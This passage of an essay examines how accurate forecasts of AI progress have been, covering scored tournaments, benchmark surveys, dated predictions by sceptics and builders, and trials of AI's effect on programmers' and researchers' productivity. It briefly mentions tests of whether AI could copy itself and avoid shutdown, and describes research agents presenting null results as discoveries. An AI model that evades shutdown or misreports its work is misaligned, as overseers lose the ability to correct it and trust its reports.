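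Muehlhauser tried to imagine what he would have believed in the 1960s. If he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have shared their enthusiasm. If he had spent more than 40 hours and seriously tried to estimate the pace of progress, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge. If he is right, a careful outsider could have made better predictions than the leading builders by consulting more of their colleagues, without knowing more about AI than any of them.

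The record before 2012 is also biased, because as long as general AI has not arrived, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, and nobody can show that any was too late. Forecasts of narrower achievements, such as winning at a particular game, can turn out to be either too early or too late, and since 2016 enough of them have come due for researchers to score them.

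## Forecasts of the past decade that have been scored

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Three years earlier, experts in a forecasting tournament had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. The experts came closer, but the two groups did about equally well across all the tournament's questions with known answers. Other forecasts from the past decade have a similarly mixed record, with some people who build AI expecting changes years too early and some sceptics expecting them years too late.

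### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each question, take the probability p that the forecaster gave, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square the result. The score is the average over all N questions:

BS = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

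Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Some authors add the errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.

Suppose Clara and David each forecast ten AI milestones, and six come true. Clara gives every milestone a 60% chance and gets a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). David gives seven of them a 90% chance and three a 10% chance. Five of the seven come true, and so does one of the three. He is on the right side of 50% seven times out of ten and knows more than Clara about which milestones are coming, but he is overconfident and scores 0.25, slightly worse than she does. If he had said 70% and 30% instead, he would have scored 0.21 and beaten her.

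A forecast needs a date and a test to be scored, because a Brier score depends on whether the event happened. A warning that AI progress will soon hit a wall has neither. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, lists "AGI 2027" among its open forecasts, which gives a date but no test. The report also graded ten of its own forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate is between 20% and 70%, depending on how much a partial hit counts.

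Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking narrow questions with clear answers. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that such questions are much tidier than the problems people face in real life. Superforecasters earned their reputation on tidy questions, mostly about the near future, but the question of when general AI will arrive is less clearly defined and covers a longer period.

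### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, and finally joined mixed groups before forecasting again. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

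By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. Besides the Olympiad, the AI questions covered MATH (problems from school mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

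| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the experts' probabilities give a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' give 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by answering 50% each time. The experts were clearly less wrong, but four questions is a very small sample, and the same improvement in language models led to all four answers.

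The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

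On both AI and climate, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did. This optimism made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, so their better AI forecasts may owe as much to a general faith in technology as to knowledge of the subject.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one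 standard deviation, much more than expertise did.

The tournament's experts came from universities, research laboratories and think tanks, and many had never trained a large model. Their results compare people who study a subject with skilled generalists, but don't measure how much building AI helps with forecasting it.

### Milestones and yearly surveys

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do particular tasks, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. The table compares four median forecasts with what developers have since announced or demonstrated.

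| Task | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker |
| Write a history essay that would get high marks at secondary school | 2026 | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest | 2050 | In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90 |
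| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | About 2022 | Erdil still expected this only in 2027 |

The researchers' forecasts were about right for poker, a few years too late for essays and about 25 years too late for the Putnam. Their forecast for laundry was at least four years too early. They had expected the Putnam, the hardest mathematics on the list, to take AI nearly 30 years longer than folding a shirt, but AI managed the Putnam first.

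Forecasters had already underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, hired professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores in a contest with prizes. They expected the best score on MATH in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%. However, when Steinhardt graded the first year's results, he also found slower progress than expected in making image recognition robust to tiny changes in a picture.

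Forecasters had become better at predicting benchmarks by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI a year later. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The starting values in the table include results from o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

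| Measure | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

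The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. It was far too low on revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With a better starting figure of about $6.4 billion, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19 billion, which was still far too low.

The same people also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The weapons question accounted for most of the error, because many forecasters doubted that AI could give real help to people with little training.

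The few results so far from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, suggest that experts still underestimate AI at programming. The panel's median forecast for the best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test drawn from programming contests, was 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on one set of those problems. Other sets may be harder or easier, so this result suggests an underestimate but isn't final.

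The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast for the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time also looks low, and METR's May result had nearly matched it. The median expert forecast implied that this length would double about every seven months and reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. If it doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo and Lifland had already estimated, it would reach about 6.4 hours.

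### Sceptics who kept score

On 1 January 2018, the sceptic Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robots and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well, though he had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from ideas researchers had already published. Large language models fit that description, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. He also expected the first laboratory demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van to inside someone's front door in 2025 or later, and says that nobody has come close.

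Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than". If he says that something will happen no earlier than 2028, he is wrong only if it happens sooner. He is right even if it happens in 2090 or never, so a date that turns out to be too early doesn't count against him. Someone who gave a very late date for everything would have a nearly perfect record until something happened unexpectedly early.

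Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own account, Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like this by the start of 2025. He did not count his prediction as wrong, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck and the cars will stop in fewer places than human drivers will.

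In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks relaxed this standard for a related prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028. He now counted services with remote human help. Waymo planned to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and would have to expand fivefold in a year to prove him wrong, so he declared the prediction correct 18 months early. If he had also counted such services for the 2032 prediction, he would have lost his main reason for not calling it a miss. An independent judge would probably have scored that prediction more harshly, but still judged most of the list in his favour.

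At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if AI's chance of success is above 91% (20,000/22,000). Marcus needs only a 9% chance that it will fail. Taking the bet is therefore much stronger evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's. A panel of judges will decide the outcome, which is an advantage over Brooks's method. *2025 in AI predictions* records another forecast by Marcus, that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

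Some of Marcus's other predictions are much harder to grade. For 2024 he predicted no massive advance in AI and no robust solution to hallucinations, and he later judged himself right. The prediction about hallucinations has held up well, but people still disagree about whether OpenAI's first reasoning model, released that September, was a massive advance.

### Builders who named dates

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", saying it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed. AI can match specialists at reading some kinds of scan, but in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. That year Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about analysing images,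 and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton knew more about image recognition than almost anyone, but reading images is only part of a radiologist's work. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and take legal responsibility for the result. Hinton knew how quickly the method was improving, but he could not infer from that how a hospital would use it.

Car executives made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars, mostly made by company leaders around 2017. Eighteen have passed their dates, and by his count none has come true, even late. Brooks is strict here too, since he doesn't accept cars that rely on remote help, but the executives were years too early even by a lenient standard. At the end of 2025 Waymo was operating in five American cities, with fewer than 2,000 cars according to an estimate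 from that August.

Companies that build the same kind of product have had very different forecasting records. Waymo promised to add two cities in 2025 and did. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October 2025 that the company's Austin taxi service would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. A month later he said only that the original fleet of 30 would double. Musk had also said that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by 2025, a forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* judges mostly false.

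In March 2025, Dario Amodei made his best-known short-range forecast, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. He did not say whose code he meant. The forecast was plainly wrong for the world as a whole but closer for the leading AI companies. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI was producing most of their code, which was still less than the "essentially all" he had said it might be writing by March 2026.

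His company, Anthropic, has made a larger forecast, saying that it expects "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. It did not define the test precisely or give a probability, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposed a checkable version and gave it about a 6% chance. Redwood's Brier score will be almost zero if that version does not come true and 0.88 if it does. Anthropic can't be scored in the same way, though a clear miss would still count against it.

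### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, according to *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP.

Kokotajlo was already known for this kind of forecast. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got almost all of it right. Two of the misses it lists were events that happened earlier than he predicted. For example, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. He also expected more AI-written propaganda than appeared. The blog's author co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge.

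AI Futures Project graded its own forecast, *AI 2027*, in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion some months later than predicted.

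The 65% depends on how the authors combined their results. They averaged within categories first so that predictions about computing power, which made up seven of the 15, would not dominate. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%. One result also depends on whether an error in their original graph is corrected. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was 66% as fast as the published graph showed, but 104% as fast as the trajectory the authors say their model should have shown.

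In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story again and found that AI was moving at roughly 75% of its pace, with a range of 70–90%. The project had also changed its method, dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of the weakest parts of the record, so the new figure does not show that AI had sped up. The mark for how much AI speeds up software research was still much lower than most of the others. It had been 17% in the first grading, and one of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mainly because the team had revised its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story.

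The group also uses the grading to forecast. At 75% of the story's pace, it calculates, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. Three other methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo's favourite starts with how much faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. He estimates that AI doubles their speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

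5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

from August 2026, or until about May 2028. If the gain doubled every seven months instead, the date would be early 2029.

The agreement between the methods made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all of them, and they admit they may have leaned unconsciously towards the answers they expected. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead had built the same model and seen the same evidence, but they differed about how far to trust it. Lifland set his dates later than the model's because it might contain mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, when the model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone and he said 2030, which he thinks now looks more accurate. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%.

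In November the group brought its forecasts forward again, to 2027, though since August its dates have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, also forecast AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), by a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one, that freely available models would fall behind, as clearly wrong. The other four are still open or too early to judge. Nobody has yet graded the central claim about 2027.

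### Benchmark scores and everyday use

Scored forecasts only partly support what people who follow AI often say, that experts underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise and overestimate how fast AI will enter ordinary use. The 2022 tournament and Hinton's forecast fit this pattern, but several other cases do not.

| Forecast | How it turned out | Fits the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, in the 2022 tournament | Came sooner than either group expected | Yes |
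| Cybench and OSWorld, in the 2025 survey | Scores higher than expected | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified, in the 2025 survey and *AI 2027* | Scores lower than expected | No |
| Robust image recognition, in Steinhardt's contest | Progress slower than expected | No |
| AI replacing radiologists (Hinton) | Much slower than expected | Yes |
| Self-driving cars (executives) | Much slower than expected | Yes |
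| Driverless taxis in one city (Brooks) | Faster than expected, if remote help counts | No |
| AI companies' revenue, in the 2025 survey | Nearly double the forecast | No |

Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 people in the 2025 survey and graded her own forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. She had been too optimistic about almost every benchmark, but she had expected the AI companies' revenue to be about $17 billion, a little over half of what they reached. She notes that this is the reverse of the usual mistake, which she thinks she made in earlier years.

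Forecasters may have been learning. In 2021 and 2022 they predicted benchmark scores that were far too low, and after several surprises they raised their forecasts. By the end of 2024 some had raised them too far, especially for tests on which AI was close to a perfect score, where the last few problems can be unusually hard or faulty. A well-known error tends to shrink or even reverse, so it is risky to raise today's forecasts just because those of 2022 were too low.

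Cotra's forecasts for 2026 suggest that AI has continued to exceed expectations. In January she thought AI would probably not be able to write a paper worthy of a leading mathematics or computer science journal by the end of the year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how she had decided by the summer that this forecast was wrong, then looked more closely and found the case less clear than she had assumed.

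Revenue is the most important exception, because it measures use. It probably grew faster than people expected because a company can buy access to an AI model in an afternoon and have its programmers using it the same day. But a hospital that wants to replace its radiologists has to satisfy regulators, insurers and patients, and a driverless taxi company has to deal with rare accidents and power cuts. Forecasts have been too early mainly where AI had to act in the physical world or take over responsibility from people, and less consistently wrong about software that people can try cheaply and check for themselves.

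### From next year's scores to the date of AGI

The evidence so far gives little reason to think that the people who forecast 2025 best are also the most reliable guides to general AI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could be chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 answered questions had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risks.

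One reason is that people who expect the same benchmark scores can disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example. Their AGI forecasts were far apart at the time, largely because Erdil thought high scores were weaker evidence than Lifland did that AI was close to doing people's jobs. They could still have disagreed about this even if both had predicted the next year's scores perfectly.

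When two people make similar short-range forecasts, the results give little reason to trust one over the other. Suppose an optimist gives an event a 50% chance and a sceptic gives it 45%. If it happens, someone who had trusted them equally should favour the optimist by 10 to 9. Favouring her by 10 to 1 would take 22 independent results of this kind, all going her way.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their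 minds.

Neither side moved much towards the other's view. They also differed little in what they expected by 2030, so few near-term events could show which side was right. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

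The study was about danger, and much of the disagreement about danger has nothing to do with dates. Benchmark results should also be better evidence of when AGI will arrive than of whether it will kill anyone, so the next few years of evidence may do more to settle timelines than earlier evidence did to settle this argument. The AI Impacts forecasts moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which shows that researchers as a group respond to what they see. The institute also chose its participants because they disagreed, so they were probably harder to persuade than most.

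But the two camps did disagree about when AI would replace people as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The worried group's median answer to the institute was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Replacing people in this sense is a much stronger condition than AGI, since people could remain in charge of machines that outperform them. Still, the two groups had similar expectations for 2030, so at least some disagreements about the distant future can persist despite a great deal of agreement about the near future.

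More of the 2022 tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes will favour the experts by nine to one, but a no will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence about who is right about 2040.

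## Whether practitioners judge their own experience correctly

People who argue from experience assume that they have judged that experience correctly. In early 2025, a group of veteran programmers believed that AI had cut the time their work took by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Newer tools probably do save programmers time, but even people at the companies that make them still find it hard to tell how much.

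### A trial decided by coin toss

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The sixteen programmers who took part regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on those projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting new work.

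Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that job or had to work without generative AI. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. The programmers finished 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each had taken. Most also recorded their screens so that METR could check.

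The trial measured the change in time due to AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. Becker and colleagues also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, some of them from frontier laboratories, and offered to pay them for accurate predictions of the result.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | A job that takes 100 minutes without AI |
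|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The machine-learning specialists knew the technology best, but they did no better than the economists and worse than the programmers. The programmers then used AI for months and hardly changed their minds.

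The evidence that the programmers misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true slowdown could have been tiny. But even if it were 2%, the programmers' belief afterwards would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

### What the programmers could not see

The programmers were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longer. Their forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. Kahneman and Klein's condition of quick, clear feedback helps to explain why, because a programmer finds out how long a job took with AI but not how long the same job would have taken without it.

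METR's screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said AI made the work less tiring, which could have led them to think it also took less time, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

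Experience also seems to have made AI less useful. The programmers lost more time on the jobs they knew best, and they reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. But *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Google in which 96 engineers did a set task about 21% faster with AI, though the confidence interval was wide. The engineers used the company's tools from the summer of 2024, which were older than those in METR's study, so the kind of work probably mattered more than the quality of the AI.

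An experienced practitioner can be right about how much AI helps her own work and still mislead others. If AI helps least on a large project she knows well, her experience is a poor guide to how much it helps a newcomer, or anyone on a small new project.

### When nobody wants to work without AI

The 2025 result soon went out of date. In August 2025, METR (2026) began another trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't prove that AI saved time.

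METR thinks these figures probably understate what AI can do, because the people and jobs that AI helps most were missing. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs to avoid doing them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, and another finished none of the jobs that had to be done without AI.

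Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of seven jobs and eight hours on each of the other three, which is 31 of the 100 hours. If she keeps those three jobs out of the trial, it will measure a saving of 10% instead of 31%.

This example assumes she knows which tasks AI helps with. The programmers in METR's trial withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time, and the 2025 trial had shown how wrong such expectations can be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, gives an average speed-up of 6% across the whole sample. An attempt to adjust for the missing tasks and people, using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, raised the estimate to about 20%.

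The people who worked a lot with several AI agents at once were also hard to measure, because they often did something else while an agent was running and then couldn't say how long either job had taken.

METR concluded that programmers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It based this largely on conversations with participants, even though its earlier trial had given people reason to distrust that kind of evidence, and it says it can tell very little from its data about the size of the improvement. But the conclusion fits other evidence, such as Karpathy's switch in December 2025 to having agents write most of his code.

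One participant in the 2025 trial had warned that this would happen. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, the programmer accepted that older models might have slowed the work down, but found it much harder to believe that newer ones would, and thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later. The programmer also described holding back jobs that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, so the 2025 trial had a selection problem too.

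### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower median answers, between 1.4 and 2 times, when asked how much more valuable their work had become, depending on the wording of the question.

A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour, when it would have taken her two days by hand. But without AI she would never have built it, and it may hardly improve her project. If she judges AI by tasks like this, she will overestimate how much it speeds up her research as a whole.

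Doing a task three times as fast means taking 67% less time, a far larger saving than METR had measured in either trial. Exaggeration can't explain the whole gap, because the survey covered different people, many of whom were using newer tools. The respondents also chose to take part, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed did so. But METR also examined the seven respondents who answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. It could find public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

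METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the 2025 trial, the explanation METR weakly favours. They may also have overcorrected, or had jobs in which AI helps less. The same doubts apply to the Anthropic staff who said in a company survey that AI cut the time for some tasks to a quarter or less.

Workers can also understate what AI can do. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the survey's title and introduction told employees that the company would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. Five employees at first gave answers that implied more capability than Anthropic's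 conclusion allowed, and the company asked only those five to clarify what they meant. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but only because other evidence supported that conclusion. It doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work well enough for such a survey to settle the question.

### How much of the research AI does

Companies can also measure how much AI does instead of relying on people's impressions. Anthropic's index of research automation uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI divided AI research into more than sixty tasks, from choosing what to work on to reporting the results, and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a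 person supervises. At level 5, nobody needs to be involved.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did not reach level 5 on any of it. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time that month.

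Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which its own models rated. Employees therefore didn't have to guess how much time they saved, but the index could repeat their mistakes if they exaggerated AI's part when they wrote to each other. The models might also rate AI's work too generously. An outsider would need to rate a sample of the same records to check this.

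Claude was doing a larger share of the work, but research hadn't sped up as much as one might expect. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic wrote that the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". The company also found that AI had not sped up progress enough to cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In August it said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

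These statements are consistent, because the slower parts of a job limit how much the faster parts can help. If a share wᵢ of the work now takes a fraction tᵢ of its former time, the overall speed-up is

speed-up = 1 / (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ)

If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took a tenth of the time it used to, the 64% on which it collaborates took two-thirds, and the last 10% took the same time, the total would be 0.026 + 0.427 + 0.1, or about 0.55 of the former time. Research would move about 1.8 times as fast. These time savings are hypothetical, but they show that AI can take part in nine-tenths of the work without doubling the speed of research. Waiting for chips to finish an experiment would reduce the speedup further.

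After 11 weeks inside Anthropic that autumn, METR estimated the pace at 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. That range fits both the company's August statement and much higher figures, so even outsiders with unusual access could not measure AI's effect precisely.

OpenAI made a bolder claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. It said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. One of its senior researchers, Noam Brown, had already told a reporter that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*

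Yet more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks by OpenAI's agents had needed human help. This is consistent with the claim, since human interns also need help and OpenAI's definition allows for it, but it shows how vague the word "intern" is. The figure also excludes tasks that the agents failed. If they succeeded at 60 of every 100 tasks, for example, they would have finished fewer than 30 on their own. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with an unclear outcome.

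OpenAI is fairly cautious about what its figures mean. By August, its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had more computing power. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced. The company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks AI can't do will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

### Handing over a whole project

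Researchers who use agents for a few hours at a time mostly see whether the code works. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent has to run an entire project. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. It could use the web but could not find the answer there. Each paper's authors then reviewed what the agent produced.

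The agents did all the engineering without help, but neither made much progress on its research question. The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had suggested directions much like those the authors had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, found no effect, and presented that as a discovery.

Both agents also gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They had AI reviewers check their drafts dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same objections that the human authors later did. The agents needed to redesign the study, but they mostly responded by adding caveats.

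Clark's forecast that AI could soon train its own successor depends on most AI research being engineering. Kirgis and colleagues support him on the engineering, but their agents were bad at ordinary judgement as well as at having brilliant ideas. For example, they were bad at knowing when a result is too weak to publish or when to start again. A researcher who has watched agents solve every coding problem she gives them may not notice this weakness, because she has been supplying the judgement herself.

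Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were low enough that a little bias wouldn't change the outcome, and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways. Both companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more of them, so the result describes AI in roughly the first half of 2026.

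### From productivity to a date

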